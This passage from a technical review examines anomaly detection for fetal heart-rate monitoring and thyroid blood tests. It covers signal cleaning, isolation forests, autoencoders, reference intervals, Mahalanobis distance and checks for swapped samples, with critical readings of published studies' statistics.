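The simplest cleaning rules remove impossible values. Bertieaux, Shateri and colleagues (2022), in *Cardiotocography Signal Abnormality Detection based on Deep Unsupervised Models*, deleted every heart rate above 200 or below 50, drew straight lines across the gaps and smoothed the result with a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbours. These rules can't catch a heart rate of 70 recorded as 140. The straight lines also have no variability. If 30% of a 20-minute window is missing, six minutes of the repaired trace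 will be perfectly smooth, and a detector may mistake a loose sensor for a fetus short of oxygen.

Wong, Albert and Davis Jones (2025), in *CleanCTG*, trained a neural network to recognise and repair each kind of error. They took 81,840 clean ten-minute stretches of recordings made before labour, from an Oxford hospital, and added five kinds of artificial error: halved rates, doubled rates, the mother's pulse, gaps and spikes. Since they had the originals, they could compare every repair with the true heart rate. The network examines each minute together with the ten minutes around it and estimates which errors are present. It corrects halved rates by doubling them and doubled rates by halving them. For the other three kinds, it predicts the true heart rate. Where it finds no error, it can keep the original signal.

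The network detected the artificial errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. On 10,190 minutes of real recordings that clinicians had marked by hand, its AUROC was 0.95, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%. It did worst on spikes, with an AUROC of 0.77. This may be partly because 76% of the artificial minutes contained a spike, compared with 4% of the real ones. The clinicians found only nine real minutes with halved rates and 23 with doubled rates, too few to show how reliably the network detects either error.

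For gaps shorter than three seconds, a straight line was about as accurate as the network, but its error rose steeply for longer ones.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether repairing traces changes the assessment made by the Dawes-Redman system, a rule-based program for traces recorded before labour. The system checks a trace after ten minutes and then every two minutes, for up to an hour, until the trace meets its criteria for normal. In 933 recordings, repair with CleanCTG cut the median time to a decision from 18 minutes to 12. Sensitivity stayed at 41%, and specificity rose from 81% to 83%.

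Other repair programs changed the results much more. After one neural network repaired the same recordings, the Dawes-Redman system had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 82%. After another network repaired them, the figures were 72% and 61%. A hospital that replaces its repair program therefore changes its detector, even if the scoring software stays the same.

CleanCTG's results may not carry over to labour, where signals are usually worse. Wong and colleagues excluded recordings from the Dawes-Redman test if any single minute was missing more than half its data. Cleaning also poses a particular risk for anomaly detection, because a network trained on clean traces fills a gap with whatever usually comes next and so could replace an unusual pattern with an ordinary one. CleanCTG occasionally mistook brief accelerations for spikes and smoothed them away. This only delayed a normal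 verdict, but it would be worse to smooth away brief decelerations in labour.

### Lost signal as information

Most cleaning methods treat gaps as unrelated to the baby's condition. Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia*, using data from 32,242 labours at a Melbourne hospital. They measured how much of the last hour of monitoring had a recorded heart rate of zero although the monitor was running and the fetus was alive. Asphyxia affected 860 babies (2.7%). The study defined it by any of several signs, including a cord pH below 7.05, a very low Apgar score or treatment for encephalopathy.

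After adjustment for recorded differences between the births, babies whose traces were missing more than 30% of the signal had 1.58 times the odds of asphyxia (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.20). In the CTU-UHB recordings the figure was 2.30, but the interval was wide (1.08 to 4.91) because there were only 41 cases. The odds also rose with the amount of signal lost. In the fifth of Melbourne traces with the most loss (above 37%), the odds were 2.21 times as high as in the fifth with the least.

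A larger study, published in the *International Journal of Gynecology & Obstetrics* in 2026, also looked at the type of sensor. It covered 46,662 labours, according to *Fetal monitor signal loss warns of asphyxia risk* (Yesil, 2026). The main group has the same numbers of labours and asphyxia cases as the Melbourne study, so these are probably the same births. The rest were 13,872 labours from Australian community hospitals and 548 from CTU-UHB.

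The researchers compared births where a scalp electrode lost more than 30% of its signal with births where an ultrasound sensor lost little. The odds of asphyxia were 3.14 times as high in the electrode group by one method of adjustment and 2.08 times as high by another. Yesil gives the absolute increase as 2.27 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 44 births with heavy signal loss from the electrode.

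The groups in this comparison differ in both the sensor and the amount of signal loss. Staff often attach an electrode because the ultrasound signal is poor or because they are already worried about the baby, so the electrode group probably started at higher risk. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Comparing births with heavy and light signal loss within the electrode group would give better evidence about the loss itself.

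A real link is plausible. Fetal movement, scalp swelling and overly frequent contractions can all disturb an electrode's contact, and such contractions also reduce the fetus's oxygen. But gaps are also related to other aspects of the birth. In Karmakar and colleagues' data, 18% of births with poor signal ended with a vacuum delivery, compared with 8% of the others. A detector that used the gaps might therefore partly be detecting difficult deliveries.

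Lost signal would also make a poor alarm by itself. Karmakar and colleagues classed 5,989 traces as having a high level of missing signal because either more than 30% was lost or the recorded rate matched the mother's pulse more than 1% of the time. These traces included 189 of the 860 asphyxia cases. Flagging every such trace would have given a sensitivity of 22% and a PPV of 3.2%, only slightly above the 2.7% rate of asphyxia among all births.

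Developers commonly delete poor-quality traces, and some have discarded up to 35% of their recordings. This is risky if asphyxia is even slightly more common in the discarded traces, because the remaining ones would then come from a healthier group than the ward's actual patients. The published error rates would be a poor guide to how the detector performs on the traces that are hardest to read.

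A rule about signal quality can exclude a whole type of birth from the training data. Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the network in *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks* only on births with a heart-rate signal in at least 70% of samples during the last 30 minutes. This restricted their data to vaginal births, presumably because staff disconnect the monitor before a caesarean. The network was therefore not trained on babies delivered by emergency caesarean because of a worrying trace.

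A better approach is to fill the short gaps but record where they were. Each window can also include the share of signal lost and the type of sensor, so that the detector can distinguish a flat heart rate from a gap that the software filled. When too little signal remains to score a window, the software should tell staff rather than treat the window as normal. Karmakar and colleagues suggest showing the accumulated loss on the monitor and updating it about every 15 minutes, which would prompt staff to adjust the sensor whether or not the loss is related to the baby's condition.

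### Windows and features

A detector meant to help during labour has to score the trace piece by piece. Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Evolution of Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Features*, divided the last six hours before birth into 18 separate 20-minute windows. Other detectors use overlapping windows. If a 90-minute window moves forward five minutes at a time, staff get a new score every five minutes, though each window shares 85 minutes of data with the one before.

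Short windows react faster, but a 20-minute window can fall entirely within the harmless flat stretch of the trace when a fetus is in deep sleep. A 90-minute window usually includes some time awake, but a three-minute fall in heart rate, which needs an urgent response, takes up only 3% of it and barely changes its averages. The first complete window also requires an hour and a half of monitoring.

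Researchers can count windows backwards from birth because they know when it happened. During labour, staff on a ward don't know whether the current 20-minute window is the last or the tenth from last.

A 20-minute window contains 4,800 heart-rate values, which most builders reduce to a few dozen features. Some of these, such as the baseline and decelerations, appear in the guidelines, while others are harder to see by eye. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues (2021) split the heart-rate fluctuation into slow waves lasting about 7 to 33 seconds, medium waves of 2 to 7 seconds and fast waves of 1 to 2 seconds. In *Prediction of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy Using Events in Fetal Heart Rate* (2023), Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues measured how long events such as decelerations lasted and counted how often one kind of event followed another. The counts preserve some of the order of events, which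 the CTG benchmarks lose.

A neural network can also learn its own features from unlabelled recordings, which are much easier to obtain than labelled ones. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model*, Vargas-Calixto, Nateghi and colleagues point out that many hospitals don't routinely test cord blood, so most of their recordings have no acidosis label. A network that learned from fetal traces identified acidosis better than a foundation model, a large network trained in advance for many uses.

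In *Artificial Intelligence-Assistant Cardiotocography*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 558,412 unlabelled items and refined it with 7,266 that experts had reviewed. The network detected decelerations with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 88%. For accelerations, its specificity was 92% but its sensitivity was only 62.5%. These figures measure agreement with experts about the trace, not the babies' health. All five researchers are affiliated with a biotechnology company.

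A midwife can check features that follow fixed rules much more easily than numbers inside a neural network. For example, if a detector flags a window because its variability is 3 beats a minute, the midwife can check that against the trace.

### How an isolation forest scores a window

The isolation forest, which did well on the small benchmarks, relies on unusual cases being easy to separate from the rest. Suppose five windows have variabilities of 2, 10, 11, 12 and 13 beats a minute, and a program cuts this range at a random point. The cut has an 8/11 (73%) chance of falling between 2 and 10, which would isolate the flat window with a variability of 2. The window at 12 has neighbours on both sides, so isolating it always takes at least two cuts.

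With many features, the program picks one at random, cuts at a random point between the lowest and highest values, and divides the windows into two groups. It then does the same within each group, choosing a new feature each time, until every window is alone. The result is a tree, and the number of cuts needed to isolate a window is its path length, *h*. A single tree depends heavily on luck. The program therefore builds many, often 100, each from a different random sample of windows, and takes the average path length, E[*h*]. The anomaly score is

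*s* = 2^(−E[*h*]/*c*(*n*))

where *n* is the number of windows in each sample and *c*(*n*) is the average path length in a random tree of that size:

*c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *H*(*k*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*. Dividing by *c*(*n*) makes scores from different sample sizes comparable, since isolating a case takes more cuts in a larger sample.

The usual sample size is 256. *H*(255) is about 6.120, so *c*(256) = 2 × 6.120 − 1.992, or about 10.2. A window that needs only 5 cuts on average scores 2^(−5/10.2), or about 0.71. One with an average path of 10.2 scores 2^(−1), which is 0.5, and one that needs 15 cuts scores 0.36. The score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter. (To save time, most programs stop after eight cuts and add an estimate for any windows that are still together.)

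A score of 0.71 means that random cuts isolate this window in about half the average number of steps, so it is not a 71% chance that the baby is ill. The score also depends on the rest of the sample, so flat traces will score low if the archive has many of them. Because each cut uses a single feature, the forest is best at finding extreme values. It usually needs more cuts to isolate a window whose features are each within their normal range but form an odd combination.

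### Learning from healthy traces only

Reconstruction methods score a trace by how badly a neural network copies it. An autoencoder compresses the trace into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from that list. Its builders train it on normal recordings only, so it becomes good at rebuilding normal traces. The anomaly score is the total difference between the original and the copy:

*s* = Σ |*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ|

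where *x*ₜ is the recorded heart rate at time *t* and *x̂*ₜ is the rebuilt one. An unfamiliar pattern should rebuild poorly and score high.

Bertieaux and colleagues tested an autoencoder and a more elaborate version called GANomaly. GANomaly compresses the trace again after rebuilding it, and its training penalises differences between the two compressed versions. It also includes a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real traces from rebuilt ones, while the first network learns to make them harder to tell apart. They say theirs was the first study to use deep anomaly detection of this kind on CTGs. Some earlier researchers had tested simpler methods on hand-picked recordings, in one case the five with the lowest pH and 80 that were clearly normal.

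They used all 552 recordings in CTU-UHB and called 182 of them abnormal. Their stated rule is a pH below 7.20 and an Apgar score below 7 one minute after birth, but with so many abnormal recordings, they probably counted either sign as enough. This is a mild definition. Varisco and colleagues report that 7% to 9% of all babies have a pH below 7.20, and that researchers sometimes choose generous cut-offs with little clinical relevance to get enough abnormal cases for training.

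The test set had 56 recordings, 19 of them abnormal. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published sensitivity and PPV.

| Method | Sensitivity | PPV | Published F1 | F1 for abnormal traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Isolation forest | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine (classifier) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
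| Random forest (classifier) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Deep neural network (classifier) | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The published F1 scores don't match the usual formula. The support vector machine found 11 of the 19 abnormal recordings and raised nine false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.56. Treating normal recordings as the target gives 0.77, and the average of the two is 0.67, the published figure. The published scores therefore seem to give half their weight to recognising normal traces. GANomaly still has the highest F1 for abnormal traces alone, but the deep classifier is level with the isolation forest. That weakens Bertieaux and colleagues' conclusion that anomaly detectors outperform classifiers on this task.

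GANomaly's lead also amounts to only a few babies. It found about 13 of the 19 abnormal recordings and raised six false alarms, while the support vector machine found two fewer and raised three more false alarms. Bertieaux and colleagues ran GANomaly five times, but always on the same 56 recordings, so the runs don't show how well it would do with other babies. It trained on normal traces, but they used labelled abnormal ones to choose its settings, so it still needed some abnormal examples.

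In *Fetal Well-Being Prediction with One-Class Gaussian Process Anomaly Detection*, Azarnir, Heiselman and Djuric (2025) also trained on healthy data, but used features that doctors can interpret. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point from the values at known points nearby. In the usual one-class version, every healthy training segment has the value 1, and the prediction for a new segment falls towards 0 as its distance from them grows. With a single training segment and a common measure of similarity, the prediction at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3.

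Their model gives each segment a "health confidence score", a continuous measure of how well the fetus seems to be. This is more useful to staff than a yes or no, because they can watch the score fall. But a clean recording of the mother's pulse could also get an excellent score.

Azarnir and colleagues report 96% accuracy in classifying segments, which would be no achievement if only 4% of the segments were abnormal.

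### From windows to a whole labour

Small error rates for single windows add up over a labour. If a detector wrongly flags 4% of healthy 20-minute windows and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in six hours of labour (18 windows) is 1 − 0.96¹⁸, or 52%. Errors in neighbouring windows tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 4%.

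Builders therefore need a rule for combining windows. Requiring three flagged windows in a row would remove many false alarms, but with 20-minute windows the alert would come an hour after the trouble began. Builders could instead flag a labour when a large share of its windows are abnormal. This rule detects long-lasting problems but is slow to detect sudden ones. If trouble starts after ten normal hours, only 9% of the labour's windows are abnormal an hour later.

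The meaning of a window may also change as labour goes on. Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Time From Labor Onset Improves the Detection of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy*, compared two classifiers on 37,522 deliveries, 342 of which led to encephalopathy from oxygen shortage. Both used 86 features from each 20-minute window. One also used the time since labour began, which improved detection. They tested both classifiers over entire labours of up to 72 hours (216 windows), which is closer to what a ward would need than a test on the last hour or two.

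### Silva and colleagues' study of 44 babies

*Longitudinal fetal heart rate analysis identifies neonates with metabolic acidemia* (Silva, Joiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result for an isolation forest on CTGs. All 44 babies in the study had acidic blood around birth, with a pH of 7.15 or lower or a base deficit of at least 10 mmol/L. Half of them also had signs of encephalopathy serious enough for therapeutic hypothermia, in which staff cool a newborn for about three days to limit brain injury. The other 22 had similar cord blood results and labours, so a doctor could not have told the two groups apart by pH.

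An isolation forest and then a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, labelled each 90-minute window of the labour as normal or abnormal. They labelled an average of 73.3% of windows abnormal in the babies who needed cooling (standard deviation 15.2 points) and 4.9% in the others (standard deviation 3.3 points). Silva and colleagues conclude that the duration of abnormal patterns is a key sign of serious harm. If they are right, the trace contains information about brain injury that cord blood does not, and staff could act on it before birth.

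One of several reasons to doubt that the gap is so large is how the windows were labelled. Silva, Qezelbash-Chamak and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the study (*Poster Session 3*) that the isolation forest sorted the windows into unusual and typical ones, and the random forest then learned to predict those labels. No obstetrician judged the windows. The random forest's agreement with the labels would show only that it had learned to copy the isolation forest, so the only evidence is the difference between the two groups of babies.

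That difference is oddly large for an isolation forest, which relies on anomalies being rare. The groups had recordings of similar length, so about 39% of all windows must have been abnormal, and patterns that common should be hard to isolate. One possible explanation is that the forest was trained on the comparison group alone, with a setting that flags about 5% of its training windows. The setting would then account for the 4.9%, and only the 73.3% would be a finding.

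It is also unclear whether the model was tested on babies outside its training data. In the 2025 version, Silva and colleagues report 100% accuracy in telling the two groups apart, but they mention no separate test group in either abstract. A separate test group is especially important because the windows overlap. If the training and test data both include windows from the same baby, a random forest can do well by recognising the baby, for example from its usual baseline. Even in a fair test, if a detector found all 22 affected babies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 85% to 100%.

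Silva and colleagues also chose the window length by increasing it in five-minute steps until the model performed best. If they began at five minutes, 90 minutes was the eighteenth length they tried. Picking the best of many lengths and then measuring performance on the same babies inflates the result. This alone probably couldn't produce a gap of 68 percentage points, but 90 minutes may not be best for other babies.

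The case-control design limits the result further. Half of these babies had encephalopathy, a far larger share than on any ward, and none was a healthy baby with normal cord blood. The study therefore can't show how many windows the detector would flag in a normal labour. It also left out sudden emergencies, so it can't show how the detector would perform in them. On a ward, staff would have to rely on the share of abnormal windows so far, because the share over the whole labour is known only when the labour is over.

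A much larger study found a far smaller difference. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues' 2023 classifier, tested on 40,976 births, flagged 61.8% of the babies who developed encephalopathy, 48.3% of those with acidosis alone and 38.8% of the healthy ones. The first two groups, which best match Silva and colleagues' comparison, differ by 13.5 percentage points. The two studies measured different things, and a better method might explain part of the contrast. But Silva and colleagues' small sample and their testing on babies used to develop the model are more likely explanations. That would change if the 90-minute model, with its settings unchanged, gave similar results on births at another hospital that included healthy babies.

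## Building a detector for thyroid results

A thyroid detector uses far less data than a CTG detector, just two or three numbers and perhaps a few results from earlier visits. Developers don't have to clean a signal or choose a window length, and the hard part is working out what a flag means.

Suppose a laboratory measures a TSH of 12 mIU/L, about three times the upper limit. The patient's thyroid may be failing. Or the patient may be healthy and the result wrong, because an antibody in the blood interfered with the test or the tube contains someone else's blood. The patient may also have recently stopped taking levothyroxine after years of good results. Doctors retest or treat a failing thyroid, the laboratory checks a doubtful result with another method, and someone has to ask the patient about missed tablets. One anomaly score can't separate these cases, so a useful detector needs separate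 checks for disease, for faulty results and for results that don't fit the patient's history or treatment.

### Reference intervals

Most of these checks use a reference interval, the range that contains the middle 95% of results from healthy people. One healthy person in 20 therefore has a result outside it. With two independent tests, about 10% of healthy people would have at least one result out of range (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

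Spencer gives the recommended method for setting TSH reference limits. A laboratory tests at least 120 volunteers who have no thyroid antibodies, no goitre, no personal or family history of thyroid disease and no medication except oestrogen. It then calculates the limits from the logarithms of their results, because taking logarithms shortens the long upper tail of TSH values.

Recruiting volunteers is expensive, so some laboratories estimate the limits from archived results. In *Establishing Thyroid Reference Intervals Through Hierarchical Cluster Analysis*, Yılmaz and Kılıç (2026) began with 97,317 results from 37,255 adults. They removed people with thyroid antibodies, extreme TSH values or a relevant diagnosis, which left 5,870.

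The study's normal range for TSH depended on age, and was 0.68 to 5.15 mIU/L at ages 18 to 28 and 0.43 to 5.67 over 65. An American survey it cites found a much steeper rise in the upper limit, from 3.5 for people in their twenties to 7.5 for people over 80. By the survey's figures, a TSH of 6 is clearly high at 25 but normal at 85. Newborns and children need their own limits, since TSH is highest after birth and reaches adult levels only after puberty.

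Age bands also create artificial jumps, because the same result can change from normal to abnormal on a patient's birthday. *From objective grouping to fuzzy reference intervals* (2025) describes limits that change gradually with age. These limits changed the classification of 7% of patients, mostly towards hyperthyroidism. That figure measures how much the choice of limits affects classification, but not whether the new classifications were better.

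In the first three months of pregnancy, the hormone hCG, which resembles TSH, stimulates the thyroid. Free T4 rises for a while and TSH falls, so a detector trained on adults who aren't pregnant would flag many healthy pregnant women. Free T4 then declines as the pregnancy continues. Each trimester therefore needs its own reference interval, but Spencer estimates that setting each one requires more than 400 healthy pregnant women, which is impractical for most hospitals.

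The numbers also depend on the assay, the test kit and machine that a laboratory uses. In a comparison that Spencer cites, all but one of 13 free T4 assays gave lower readings than the reference method. When Yılmaz and Kılıç applied their intervals to 2,297 people from an American health survey, three-quarters fell outside the free T4 limits, including many with no thyroid disease. Yılmaz and Kılıç attribute this to differences between assays, which is far more plausible than most of those people having abnormal free T4.

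Their TSH intervals transferred better, but the results were still modest. Sensitivity and specificity totaled between 117% and 124%, where guessing gives 100% and a perfect test gives 200%. This may be partly because participants reported their own thyroid disease, and some thyroid conditions don't change hormone levels.

A detector can allow for all this by converting each result to a standard score:

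*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *x* is the result, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation among healthy people of the same age and stage of pregnancy, measured with the same assay. For TSH, all three are calculated from logarithms. If the scores follow a bell curve, the limits of the reference interval are at −1.96 and +1.96.

### A detector for two hormones

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient's pair of results lies from the centre of the healthy cloud, taking the cloud's shape into account. For two standard scores it is

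*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*rz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

where *z*₁ is the score for log TSH, *z*₂ is the score for free T4 and *r* is the correlation between them in healthy people. The feedback loop makes the correlation negative. Suppose it is −0.3. If the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 5% of healthy people have a *D*² above 5.99, which can serve as the threshold.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives its laboratory's reference intervals as 0.38 to 4.34 mIU/L for TSH and 0.81 to 1.89 ng/dL for free T4. The following comparison applies these intervals to two imaginary patients.

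| Patient | TSH (score) | Free T4 (score) | *D*² | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 (−1.8) | 0.85 (−1.8) | 9.3 | Yes |
| B | 3.9 (+1.8) | 0.85 (−1.8) | 5.0 | No |

For patient A, *D*² = (3.24 + 1.94 + 3.24) / 0.91 = 9.3. For patient B, the middle term changes sign, and *D*² = (3.24 − 1.94 + 3.24) / 0.91 = 5.0.

All four results are within their reference intervals, so a laboratory that checked each one separately would flag none of them. But patient A's free T4 is low enough that TSH should have risen, and it hasn't. The detector correctly flags this combination, which could be caused by pituitary disease, another illness or a faulty test.

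Patient B's results are more typical of early hypothyroidism, in which free T4 falls and TSH rises. The detector does not flag them because healthy people's results vary in the same direction, forming an oval cloud that stretches from low TSH with high free T4 to high TSH with low free T4. Early hypothyroidism moves a patient's results along the oval's long axis. Both scores must reach 1.97 in that direction before the detector flags them, compared with 1.45 in patient A's direction.

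As a result, the detector flags a TSH above about 5.5 when free T4 is exactly average, but only above about 5.8 when free T4 is one standard deviation below average, even though the lower free T4 makes a failing thyroid more likely. A stronger correlation makes the problem worse. At −0.6, patient A's *D*² rises to 16.2 and patient B's falls to about 4.

The remedy is to use medical knowledge about which direction is harmful. A score for hypothyroidism alone could be

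*h* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √(2 − 2*r*)

which is high only when TSH is high relative to free T4. With *r* = −0.3, the divisor is 1.61, and 5% of healthy people score above 1.64. Patient B scores 3.6 / 1.61, or 2.2, and gets a flag. The false-alarm rate among healthy people is still 5%, but all the false alarms now come from the side where hypothyroid patients are found.

This measure gives Patient A a score of 0, so it can't replace the Mahalanobis distance. A laboratory could run both and label the flags differently, one as possible hypothyroidism and the other as results that don't fit together. Using both would flag more than 5% of healthy people unless the laboratory raised both thresholds.

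### Learning the direction from labelled patients

A program can also learn the harmful direction from patients whose diagnosis is known. Duch and colleagues did this with the data behind the Thyroid and Annthyroid benchmarks, whose class names are disputed. They extracted rules from the first year's patients and tested the rules on the next year's.

The rules identify both forms of hypothyroidism from TSH and the free thyroxine index, but they assign the subclinical form only if the patient isn't taking thyroxine and hasn't had thyroid surgery. They class everybody else as healthy.

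The optimised rules classified 99.36% of the test patients correctly, making 22 errors. Because 92.7% of these patients were healthy, classifying everyone as healthy would have produced 250 errors. Duch and colleagues report that the rules' errors were to place healthy people with results close to a cut-off in a hypothyroid group. The best neural networks had an error rate of about 1.5%, more than twice that of the rules.

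Nearest-neighbour methods did poorly on these data, even with thousands of patients to compare against. In *A novel meta learning based stacked approach for diagnosis of thyroid syndrome*, a nearest-neighbour classifier also did poorly, with the lowest accuracy of four methods (91%, compared with 95% for a neural network).

The likely reason is that the distance calculation gives every difference between patients equal weight. Suppose a program rescales each measurement to run from 0 to 1, and the highest TSH in the data is 500. The gap between a normal TSH of 2 and a high one of 8 is then 0.012, while the gap between a man and a woman is 1. A hypothyroid woman's nearest neighbours may therefore be healthy women of her age. A rule that uses only TSH and the thyroxine index avoids this problem. Neighbour-based detectors did much better on the Thyroid benchmark, which leaves out the yes-or-no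 entries.

More complex methods haven't clearly improved on the rules. *Comprehensive framework for thyroid disorder diagnosis* reports 97.21% accuracy for a random forest whose inputs were chosen by a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and varies the best solutions so far. The study also used thyroid data from UCI, but perhaps a different version, so the comparison is approximate.

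The condition about thyroxine in the rules matters because a high TSH in someone who already takes the hormone usually means that the dose is too low or the patient has missed tablets, rather than a new diagnosis. A detector trained on the six numbers in the benchmarks cannot make that distinction.

### Predicting thyroid disease from other blood tests

Many people have routine blood tests that don't include TSH. Thyroid hormone affects most organs, so those tests may show signs of thyroid disease. *Screening Thyroid Dysfunction Using Machine Learning with Routine Blood Tests* (Syed-Abdul and Diaz, 2025), a study protocol, describes models that screen for thyroid dysfunction without TSH or free T4. They use 39 routine measurements, such as blood counts, cholesterol and markers of liver and kidney function. In pilot data from a Taipei university's hospital records, the AUROC was between 0.85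 and 0.90. Haemoglobin, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and blood fats were among the most useful predictors.

An AUROC in this range could correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each. *2026 ETA guideline on interference in immunoassay measurements* (Campi, Feldt-Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of people have an overactive or underactive thyroid. Among 1,000 people, the program would then flag about 66 of the 83 with thyroid disease and 183 of the 917 without it. About one in four people flagged would have thyroid disease, compared with one in 12 people picked at random. That could be worthwhile, because the next step is only a TSH test.

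The real figure may well be lower, because many people in the 8% already have a diagnosis and undiagnosed disease is rarer. Syed-Abdul and Diaz used diagnoses, prescriptions and hormone results to identify who had thyroid disease in the pilot. These patients often had symptoms that led a doctor to order the test, so their routine results may be more abnormal than those of people with undetected disease who come for an ordinary health check.

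### Comparing a result with the patient's last one

Two recent studies tested ways to detect faulty thyroid assay results by checking whether the values are believable. Gao and colleagues built a system to identify which results a laboratory can release without human review. Imamura, Nishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Interference in thyroid function tests using the electrochemiluminescence immunoassay*, searched for results that antibodies had distorted.

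Two other studies used only blood counts, which measure the cells in a blood sample. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, looked for swapped samples. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, looked for samples diluted with fluid from a drip.

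| Study | Tests | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Thyroid | 17,812 specimens in routine use, after adjustments | 77.8% released without review |
| Imamura and colleagues | Thyroid | 124,615 patients | 283 suspected and 71 confirmed cases of interference |
| Sürmeli and colleagues | Blood counts | 799,721 samples before filtering, with simulated swaps | F1 above 0.90 with three measurements |
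| Maucione and colleagues | Blood counts | 1,000 expert-reviewed cases at each of two institutions | Sensitivity 35–40%, PPV 81% |

The oldest of these checks compares a result with the same patient's previous one. It suits TSH well, because one person's TSH varies much less than TSH varies between people. Gao and colleagues set the limit with the reference change value, the largest percentage change that normal variation would usually explain:

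RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(*CV*ₐ² + *CV*ᵢ²)

*CV*ₐ is the assay's own variation and *CV*ᵢ is the natural variation within a person, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results vary. For TSH, *CV*ₐ is 7.1% and *CV*ᵢ is 21.2%, which gives a limit of 62.0%. For free T4, they are 7.0% and 7.7%, which gives a limit of 28.8%.

The system holds a result for review if it differs by more than this percentage from one in the previous 60 days. Very low results have a separate rule, since a tiny change in them is a large percentage. Measuring change as a percentage of the old result makes the check more sensitive to rises than to falls. A TSH that rises from 2.0 to 3.3 has changed by 65% and is held, but a fall from 3.3 to 2.0 is a 39% change and passes. Comparing the logarithms of the results would treat the two changes alike.

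The 60-day window is a compromise. Only 7.3% of repeat tests came within 14 days of the last one, while 62.0% came within 60, so a shorter window would leave most patients without an earlier result to compare. But 60 days is also long enough for treatment to work, so a patient whose TSH falls from 15 to 3 on levothyroxine would trigger the same flag as a swapped sample. The laboratory's computer had no structured data on medication, so staff had to tell these cases apart. With prescription dates, software could separate an expected response to treatment from an unexplained change.

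Gao and colleagues added ten logic rules for combinations of results that contradict normal physiology. Two of the rules hold results in which TSH and any thyroid hormone are both low or both high. The other eight hold results in which one thyroid hormone is high and another is low.

The logic rules are designed to catch errors, not disease, so they allow a high TSH with a low free T4, the usual pattern of hypothyroidism. They would also pass patient A in the earlier example, whose TSH and free T4 were both still in range. Adding a Mahalanobis distance could flag results that the rules pass.

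In one week, the rules flagged 75 of 5,668 specimens (1.3%), and endocrinologists agreed that all 75 needed attention. In a later trial, the full system passed 4,540 specimens. Senior staff rechecked 151 of them and found no errors. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 2% of the passed specimens (about 90) were errors, a sample of 151 would include none of them about one time in 20.

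After Gao and colleagues loosened some limits, the median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes. Two of the ten researchers work for Siemens Healthineers, which made the laboratory's analysers and the software that ran the rules.

### Swapped and diluted samples

Sürmeli and colleagues estimate that about one blood sample in 1,000 comes from the wrong patient, and probably more, because many swaps go unreported. Nobody has a large archive of confirmed swaps, so researchers simulate them. Sürmeli and colleagues paired each patient's consecutive samples, then exchanged the later sample in about half the pairs between patients on the same ward on the same day. They then trained a random forest to distinguish swapped pairs from real ones, using the differences between the two samples in up to nine measurements.

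Three measurements were enough for an F1 above 0.90: the average size of the red blood cells, the variation in their size and the amount of haemoglobin in each. These probably work well because they differ between people but change slowly in any one person.

But half of the pairs in this test were swaps. A program with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have an F1 of 0.90 on such data. On a ward where one sample in 1,000 is swapped, the same program would raise about 100 false alarms for each swap it found. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, describe a study of mostly children in which the estimated PPV ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the threshold.

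Programs can still be better than people at this task. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024), a review of earlier work, reports that the best of eight programs classified 92% of cases correctly from six chemistry tests, compared with 78% for 50 laboratory professionals. The review also describes a swap detector that ran on live results and flagged 217 samples. The researchers checked the records of 23 of the patients and found that most of the changes in their results had a medical explanation, such as dialysis.

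None of these swap studies used thyroid results, but a rough calculation suggests that comparing TSH values would catch only about 43% of swaps between healthy people. This assumes that the two people are drawn at random from the population behind Gao and colleagues' reference interval, and that the check flags changes above the 62% limit. It would miss the other swaps because many healthy people have similar TSH values. A laboratory that also has a blood count from the same visit would do better to use both.

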